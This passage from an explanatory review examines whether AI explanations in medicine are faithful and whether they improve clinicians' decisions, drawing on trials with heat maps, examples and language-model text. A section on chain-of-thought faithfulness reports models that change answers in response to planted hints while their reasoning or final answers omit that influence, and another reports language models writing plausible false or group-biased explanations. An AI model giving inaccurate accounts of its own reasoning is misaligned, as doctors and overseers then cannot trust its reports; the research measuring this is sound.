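Rahman and colleagues also judged an explanation by whether it named the vital sign that set off the warning. But the model may have predicted the warning hours earlier from something else, so the list that looked wrong could have been the faithful one. The clinicians chose between the lists by how plausible they seemed. They expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff, who are presumably the least able to notice a bad one.

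### Why the reader can't tell

Without access to the model's calculation, a doctor can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. An implausible one may mean that the model has learned something odd, or that the explanation is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes work by Stenwig and colleagues on several models that predict deaths in intensive care. The Shapley rankings of the models' inputs often conflicted with medical knowledge and with each other. A doctor who saw only the rankings couldn't have known whether the models or the explanations were wrong.

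A sensible-looking explanation can be more dangerous than an odd one, because it gives the doctor no reason to investigate. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared heat-map methods on a network that reads breast MRI scans. In the cancer cases, most methods that explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the tumour, yet they differed widely in how well they identified the regions that affected the network's output. An inaccurate explanation can be even harder to notice when it is fluent text from a language model.

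Clarity isn't a reliable sign of faithfulness either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with different versions of the Shapley chart. Participants gave the lowest clarity rating to the version that did best on a standard faithfulness test.

Checking an explanation means running the model again on altered inputs, as some Allegheny screeners did by hand. Few operators have the time or access, so the developer has to do it, unless the model is interpretable and needs no separate explanation.

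### What a developer can test before release

A deletion test checks whether the inputs an explanation ranks highest affect the output. The developer removes inputs in ranked order and sees whether the prediction falls faster than it does when they are removed in random order. For the hospital patient, removing lactate lowers the predicted risk more than removing age does, so an explanation that ranks lactate first passes.

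The test can fail when one input backs up another. Suppose a model starts at a risk of 10%, adds 20 points if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and adds 8 points if the patient is over 75. A patient with all three has a risk of 38%. Removing lactate changes nothing, because low blood pressure still adds the 20 points. Removing age lowers the risk to 30%, so an explanation that names age scores higher than one that names lactate. If the developer instead keeps one input and removes the other two, lactate alone gives 30% and age alone gives 18%, so the explanation that names lactate scores higher. Both versions of the test are in common use.

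The result also depends on what replaces the deleted input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this choice can decide which explanation method performs best, even when the model is a weighted sum. For example, if the score is 3a + b and a case has a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b should rank first. But if the developer instead adds the same random amount to either input, the score changes three times as much for a, so a should rank first.

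With images, the replacement may be unlike anything in the network's training data. When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out parts of the MRI scans, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they made the network skip those parts, the best method scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. With the blackout test alone, the best heat maps would have looked hardly better than chance. Skipping parts works only for certain kinds of network. Picard and colleagues propose generating a neutral replacement image for each network. They found that this removed information with less distortion than existing options.

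A developer can also test stability by rerunning the explanation or changing the input slightly. Instability is a warning sign, although a faithful explanation should change suddenly wherever the model does, as the breast-lesion score does at age 60. A stable explanation may still be wrong. An edge detector, for example, gives the same picture every time without using the model at all. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing SHAP's sample into a few typical cases made the results much more stable, but the top three inputs often differed from those that SHAP gave with all the training data.

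Checking that the attributions add up to the model's output is much less informative. Methods designed to make them add up pass this check automatically (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

All these tests are indirect because, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, the correct attributions for a real model are usually unknown. A developer can avoid this problem by building a model with a known rule, such as one that uses only lactate, and checking that the explanation gives age no points. Writing the rule into the model is safer than training a model on invented patient data that fit the rule, because a trained model might learn to use a correlated input instead.

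An explanation method that passes a test on a simple rule may still fail on a network with millions of weights. When inputs interact, even knowing the rule doesn't determine which explanation is right. For the hospital patient, we know the model's output for every combination of age and lactate, but there are still three defensible ways to divide the points.

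## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

On average, explanations make little difference to the accuracy of people who can already see the AI's output. An explanation can lead people to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. The net effect depends partly on how often the AI is right.

### How accuracy and over-reliance can rise together

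Suppose doctors check 100 X-rays for pneumonia with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the doctors follow 90% of its correct advice and overrule 40% of its wrong advice, so they get 72 + 8 = 80 cases right. Explanations make the AI more convincing, so the doctors now follow 96% of its correct advice but overrule only 20% of its wrong advice, and they get 76.8 + 4 = 80.8 cases right.

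| Cases the AI gets right | Explanations | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Total correct | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | No | 72 | 8 | 80 | 12 |
| 80 of 100 | Yes | 76.8 | 4 | 80.8 | 16 |
| 60 of 100 | No | 54 | 16 | 70 | 24 |
| 60 of 100 | Yes | 57.6 | 8 | 65.6 | 32 |

A researcher who measured only accuracy would call the explanations a small success with the better AI, although the doctors now accept 16 of its mistakes instead of 12. With the worse AI, exactly the same behaviour costs them 4.4 correct decisions. In general,

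accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the share of correct advice that people follow, and c is the share of wrong advice that they overrule. These explanations raise a by 6 percentage points and lower c by 20, so they break even when 0.06p = 0.20(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 77%. An AI that is right 80% of the time in the developer's tests could easily drop below that at a hospital with different patients.

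The total also weights all mistakes equally. With the better AI, explanations prevent 4.8 rejections of correct advice but add 4 acceptances of wrong advice. If the rejections would mostly have led to unnecessary scans, while the acceptances lead to untreated pneumonia, patients are worse off even though accuracy went up.

Doctors may not notice when an AI gets worse, and so may not protect themselves by relying on it less. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers cut from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even when the researchers asked directly, only 37.5% said the AI had got worse. An abrupt failure like this should be easier to spot than the slow decline a hospital is more likely to face.

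A doctor who agrees with an AI may have reached the same answer alone, so researchers measuring reliance often ask for a decision, show the AI's advice and then ask for a final decision. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as appropriate reliance, and so does keeping a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Explanations and other aids improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so these results may not apply to software that shows the AI's answer straight away.

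### What the pooled experiments show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people classified cases, and Haag compared the share they got right across groups that had different kinds of support. Because the tasks varied so much, the analysis uses a standardised difference:

d = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

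The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If it is 10 percentage points, a d of 0.5 means that the group with explanations scored 5 points higher on average.

| Explained AI compared with | Standardised difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI without explanations, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI without explanations, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
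| AI without explanations, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

People make clearly better decisions with explained AI than with no AI, but most of that benefit seems to come from the AI's answer. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanations would add about one point. This may be an overestimate, because the less careful experiments found larger effects. Common faults were not reporting how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants afterwards. When Haag left out the experiments at high risk of bias, the effect of explanations fell to 0.07 standard deviations, with a range that included zero.

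Explanations could still help a lot or do harm in some situations, even if the average doesn't show it. The arithmetic above suggests that the AI's accuracy may matter, but Haag couldn't test its influence because most experiments either didn't report the necessary data or were too similar. The analysis also left out experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, since practice in one condition can affect the next. Many medical experiments have that design, so the results apply only loosely to hospitals.

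Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation. The standardised difference from unexplained AI was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first was distinguishable from zero, but the other two estimates were too imprecise to show that those types work less well. Haag suggests that an explanation has to fit the task. For example, a counterfactual might help someone explore how a model behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

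Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In one of those three, clinicians also accepted more of the correct advice and did better overall, as in the example with 80 correct answers.

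Explanations may add so little because they don't address the main reason people use AI predictions badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although a radiologist and an AI may both misread the same shadow on an X-ray. A heat map over the shadow wouldn't show how much weight the AI's prediction deserves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to have them work together.

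In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals made diagnoses before seeing an AI's advice, on tasks that included reading knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

### Trials with heat maps and other image explanations

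*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the individual trials covered here. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. A random half of the participants also got heat maps with the predictions.

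Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Clinicians using the biased model were therefore about two points more accurate with heat maps, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (95% range −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left them less accurate than they were without AI.

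The heat maps don't seem to have made the biased advice more persuasive here, but they didn't help enough to offset the harm it did. On these averages, an AI without heat maps would do more harm than good if it behaved like the biased model in more than about a fifth of cases, compared with about a third for an AI with heat maps. These figures are rough because the trial's estimates are uncertain, but they show why a hospital can't rely on heat maps to protect against a biased model.

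The kind of explanation can matter even when advice is equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues' review includes two studies in which explanations of a particular case did better than more general ones. In one, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six. Some saw boxes around the regions that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a prototype, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, next to the patient's.

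When the AI's advice was right, the physicians who saw boxes were 92.8% accurate, compared with 85.3% for those who saw prototypes. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be chance. Since six of the eight pieces of advice were correct, overall accuracy works out to about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with prototypes. The physicians who saw boxes also decided faster. They were quicker to go along with the advice whether or not it was right, which is useful when the AI is accurate but risky when it is poor.

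Nobody in this experiment got the AI's advice without an explanation, so it can't show that the boxes were better than no explanation. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the prototypes by hand. Real software might highlight the wrong part of the lung, and then the boxes could lose their advantage.

More explanation can lead to worse decisions. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested how different amounts of explanation affected breast cancer diagnosis by 28 health professionals. The online experiment used an interrupted time series design, which measures the same people repeatedly as conditions change. The simplest version showed only the AI's suggestion, and others added confidence scores, maps of the tumour's location or both. The more detailed explanations reduced accuracy compared with the simplest version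 and were harder to understand, but had no significant effect on trust. The sample was small, and because participants were tested repeatedly, tiredness could account for some of the decline in accuracy.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

A newer trial, reported in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), had more favourable results. In it, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. Someone who was right 80% of the time without AI would then be right about 88% of the time.

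This figure doesn't show how much the annotations helped, because it combines their effect with that of the AI's answer and leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier report of the same trial. They found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding, but did not save the readers any time.

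They also concluded that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This may partly reflect how often the AI was right. With 40 correct and 10 wrong predictions, a reader who rejects 15% of the correct ones and accepts half of the wrong ones makes six mistakes from under-reliance and five from over-reliance. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 50 cases, the same rates would lead to 4.5 mistakes from under-reliance and 10 from over-reliance. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its AI is before deciding which problem to worry about more.

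*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that heat maps can reduce over-reliance. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

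That is a big improvement, but the study's design may have exaggerated it. The radiologists always used the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports gaps of at least a month between rounds, which would have helped them forget the images but not what they had learned about the AI. If the heat maps still reflected the network's original answer, they could also have clashed with the altered recommendation and helped the radiologists spot it. When a network makes a real mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty calculation and may match the wrong answer.

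The least experienced radiologists in this study were the most easily misled, and heat maps helped them the most. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also mattered. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI had been right about the first ten mammograms, which gave all of them a reason to trust it.

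Less specialised doctors may also have more to gain from good explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly helped internal medicine and emergency doctors but made only a slight difference to radiologists. The non-radiologists would presumably find it harder to recognise a bad annotation. Experiments with language models raise the same concern. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* quotes a researcher who says wrong explanations are most likely to mislead people with the least medical knowledge.

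### Why a review of medical imaging looks more positive

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. The share reporting an improvement, 68%, is much higher than the five in 13 (38%) that Jackson and colleagues found, and seems hard to reconcile with Haag's tiny average effect.

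Part of the answer is what the studies compared. Ud Din and colleagues accepted either AI without explanations or no AI at all as a baseline. One of their examples of a positive result is a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy in reading brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. With the AI's predictions alone, it had already reached 87.7%. The heat maps added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that people changed because of them were changes for the worse. Putting this study next to Jabbour and colleagues' trial shows how much the comparison matters:

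| Trial | No AI | AI without heat maps | AI with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The quality of the studies also matters. About two thirds of them had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias and eight as having a low risk. Counting positive results gives a study of four readers as much weight as one of 100. As the review describes them, none of the eight low-risk studies found that explanations made clinicians more accurate than the AI's output alone. These eight include the neurosurgeon study and the breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians. Several of the other low-risk studies measured only whether clinicians understood or liked the explanations.

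Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped people from following wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used designs intended to make clinicians question the AI. In a larger experiment that the review discusses separately, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with extra numerical information reduced over-reliance. The researchers had made those explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to poor software.

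Ud Din and colleagues think example-based explanations are more promising than heat maps because they make clinicians compare possibilities. In the strongest supporting study they cite, with 118 participants, counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two attribution methods did. But the participants weren't experts, and all of them saw some kind of explanation. Haag's analysis doesn't show an advantage for examples, and in the chest X-ray experiment the prototypes did worse than the boxes.

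Prototype explanations can also affect some people differently from others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. An AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but some sonographers did worse when the predictions came with prototype explanations. An average could easily hide this, so a hospital that trials an explanation should look at individual results as well.

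### From test cases to real patients

Most of this evidence comes from people working through prepared cases. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, and four of the 51 in Ud Din and colleagues', took place in real clinical settings. In one of those four, 45 emergency doctors used an AI with heat maps to help diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays during their normal work. The AI was accurate, but the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. Another of the four, at three medical centres, did report a significant improvement.

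AI predictions may help less in practice than in experiments. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a hospital study of 9,954 head CT scans in which AI help did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or shorten the time to a report. This result is compatible with the brain-scan trial, which included many readers with less experience and whose headline accuracy figure counted only cases in which the AI was right.

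Prepared cases can also make over-reliance look worse than it would be on a ward. Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the AI's recommendations, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' trial used the biased model. A deployed system should make fewer mistakes, and a doctor who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient again or order another test. But the doctor may have only a few seconds to look at the explanation, and staying alert for rare mistakes is harder.

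None of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians long enough to see whether they got better at judging when to trust the AI or stopped reading the explanations. Researchers also almost never measured what happened to patients. A hospital that adds heat maps to its software can't yet tell from these studies whether its doctors will still use them after six months, or whether using them will improve patients' health.

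## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

Most explanations in the trials so far were heat maps, boxes or scores, which a doctor has to interpret. A language model can give the reasons in full sentences, which are easier to follow and often more persuasive. In one large experiment, written explanations helped lay people more than any other kind when the AI was right and misled them more when it was wrong, but doctors reacted quite differently.

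Language models write explanations in two situations. A hospital may use one to put an ordinary risk model's attribution scores into words, or a doctor may ask one for a diagnosis and get both the answer and the reasons from it. The hospital can at least check the text against the scores, while the doctor can usually check the reasons only against the patient.

### Putting another model's reasons into words

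In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain decisions to people whom a predictive model had turned down, for instance for a loan. Each prompt contained the three largest Shapley values, the person's details and the typical values among people the model had accepted. For one loan applicant, the explanation was that the 48-month repayment period had counted most against them, because approved applicants averaged about 18 months.

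A written explanation is much easier to use than a score of +0.135. But some language models made plausible false statements, triggered by particular values in the person's record. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups got less accurate explanations. When the prompt mentioned characteristics such as sex or race, the models also explained less, or wrote more negatively, for groups that have faced discrimination or that people stereotypically associate with worse outcomes. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and leaving the characteristics out of the prompt mostly removed the differences in detail and tone. A public agency could therefore have a fair model and still give some families worse explanations.

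Software can catch some of these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the Shapley values. For the earlier hospital patient, it would catch a text that ranked age above lactate, described lactate as lowering the risk, or gave the patient's age as 18 instead of 81. A sentence such as "High lactate, probably from sepsis, raises the risk" would pass those three checks, although sepsis does not appear in the attributions.

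High ratings for a written explanation don't show that it helps anyone make decisions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues scored their written heart-failure explanations 0.79 for helping readers make sense of the prediction, compared with 0.27 for raw Shapley values. The inputs mentioned in the written version made up 94% of the total attribution. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarly well-rated texts improved decisions about forecasts of a household's electricity use.

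Language models stood in for non-expert readers as the judges. In one task, they had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the attributions and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text. The text didn't improve accuracy in any of the five tasks, but it did raise confidence, and a control experiment suggested that having some text mattered more than its content. Text also made the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on unusual data. We can't tell from these results how people would do, but they are a good reason to run the test on people.

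### When a language model explains its own answer

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, calculating each piece from everything before it. If it writes step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can change it. The original question is still part of the input too, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. If the model gives its answer first, the reasons it writes afterward can't have produced that answer.

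Training doesn't guarantee that a language model will accurately explain how it reached an answer. Developers can reward a model for correct answers and for text that people like, and it can do well on both without describing its own calculation.

Researchers usually measure this with hints. Suppose a doctor asks about an X-ray and the model answers "heart failure". The doctor asks again, adding "A colleague thinks this is pneumonia", and the model switches to pneumonia. The colleague's opinion evidently affected the answer. If the model's reasoning discusses only the shadows on the X-ray, it has left out something that mattered. The usual score is

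acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young also cites Chen and colleagues' 2025 test of two earlier models.

| Model | Text examined | Acknowledgement rate |
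|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 test) | Reasoning | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 test) | Reasoning | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of Young's 12 | Reasoning | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of Young's 12 | Reasoning | 89.9% |
| All 12, by keyword search | Reasoning | about 87.5% |
| All 12, by keyword search | Final answer | about 28.6% |

The last two rows matter most to operators. Many products hide the reasoning or replace it with a short summary, so a doctor may see only the final answer, which omitted the hint about 71% of the time. Suggestions from another person are a particular worry in medicine because referral letters contain many of them. The models acknowledged that kind of hint in 53.9% of cases.

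These percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the colleague's remark might lead a model to consider pneumonia, and the model might then find real signs of pneumonia and base its answer on them. A model may also mention a hint while checking an answer it reached without using the hint. A low rate is therefore good evidence that explanations leave something out, but it doesn't show that everything in them is false.

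Another approach is to delete reasoning steps one at a time and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which Afolabi and colleagues did this with medical questions and counted a step as a cause only if deleting it changed the answer. As with deleting inputs from a risk model, the test can miss a step that contributed to the answer if another step can take its place.

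A language model's diagnosis can be correct even when the reasons it gives are wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams, compares the models to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but will miss the patient whose heart trace points to something else. Seeing a model get 20 cases right gives a doctor some evidence that it is accurate, but very little evidence that its explanations are sound.

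### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) is the most detailed comparison of written explanations with other kinds. It reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians.

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. An image model gave its own verdict, which was right for exactly ten of the 12. Participants saw one of four displays, assigned at random:

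- the prediction and the model's confidence
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same with similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can analyse images

GPT-4V explained verdicts that a different model had reached. Half the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's verdict and again afterwards. The rest saw the verdict first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

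The AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The gain depended on the display and on whether the AI was right:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Every explanation made people follow the AI more, and the written one had the largest effect. When the AI was correct, lay people benefited more from the text than from heat maps or similar images, even when three dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

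The written explanations applied a vague criterion to a borderline feature more often than they invented a symptom, which was rare. In one case, the AI wrongly classified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and its explanation was that one half didn't match the other. That is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a lay person looking at a slightly uneven mole would find the explanation hard to dispute.

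On these averages, people with written explanations do better than they would with no AI only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. For people with only the prediction, the threshold is about 63%. So if the AI is accurate enough to be worth using, the written explanation gives the higher average accuracy. But most of the overall improvement came from correctly recognising harmless moles, and a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

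The physicians had a harder task. They saw only a photograph and had to type up to three possible diagnoses, with AI advice that was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 25.8 points with the plain prediction and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, the smallest gain of the four. The written explanation's 8.1-point disadvantage could be due to chance (95% range −20.7 to 4.4 points).

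Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protects people from bad advice, but accuracy of 11.5% can't fall much. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and copies the AI's wrong answer doesn't lower the average.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of expertise. They classed a participant as deferential if every correct answer came on a case where the AI was right. More of the students than the physicians met this definition. But someone who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong would also meet it, so the measure partly reflects skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others.

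One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a result that looks much better for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In this 2026 experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, for 2,020 assessments in all. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses.

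A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Gain over no AI, in points (95% range) | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
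| List of five | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly beat having no AI. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points, though the range (0.3 to 14.2) only just excluded zero. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

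The table's last column only partly supports that. Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses, but about as often as when it gave the diagnosis alone. When its diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained errors, they still accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time. They seem to have been judging the diagnosis more than the reasons.

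Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The extra correct case could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But the format no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that this restriction also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

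Adjusting for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills also weakens the comparison. The advantage over a diagnosis alone was then 7.0 points, with a range that included zero, and the advantage over the list shrank to 3.9 points, which could easily be chance. The advantage over having no AI held up better, at 15.1 points.

In the published example, GPT-4's "step-by-step" text begins with the diagnosis, a cancer that had spread from the eye, and then lists the findings that fit it. Since the diagnosis came first, the listed steps couldn't have produced it. The text may still be useful, because a radiologist can check whether those findings are in the scan and the case description. An explanation can help a reader test an answer even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

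### Why written explanations seem to help in one trial and not the other

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. The 12.2-point gain is in comparison with no AI, and the primary care physicians who got written explanations also did much better than without AI. Neither trial firmly shows that a written explanation makes a doctor more accurate than the same advice without one, which is consistent with the small average effect in the pooled experiments.

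The skin experiments tested the effect of the explanation alone, because the image model's output stayed the same regardless of the display. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote the explanation and the diagnosis together, so changing the format also changed the advice. A hospital choosing a prompt may care only about the combined effect, but that effect doesn't show whether the radiologists benefited from reading the reasons.

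The reader's starting point probably explains most of the gap between doctors and lay people. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Radiologists can also look for each finding in the images, whereas someone with no training can't really check whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter.

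By that reasoning, less experienced doctors should gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* partly supports this. Lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers sharply reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought didn't restore it.

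### When the explanation cites sources

Explanations that look well supported can mislead even expert doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites what it finds. The 46 physicians in the study worked in dermatology, and almost half had ten or more years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions. They then saw the system's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

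Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

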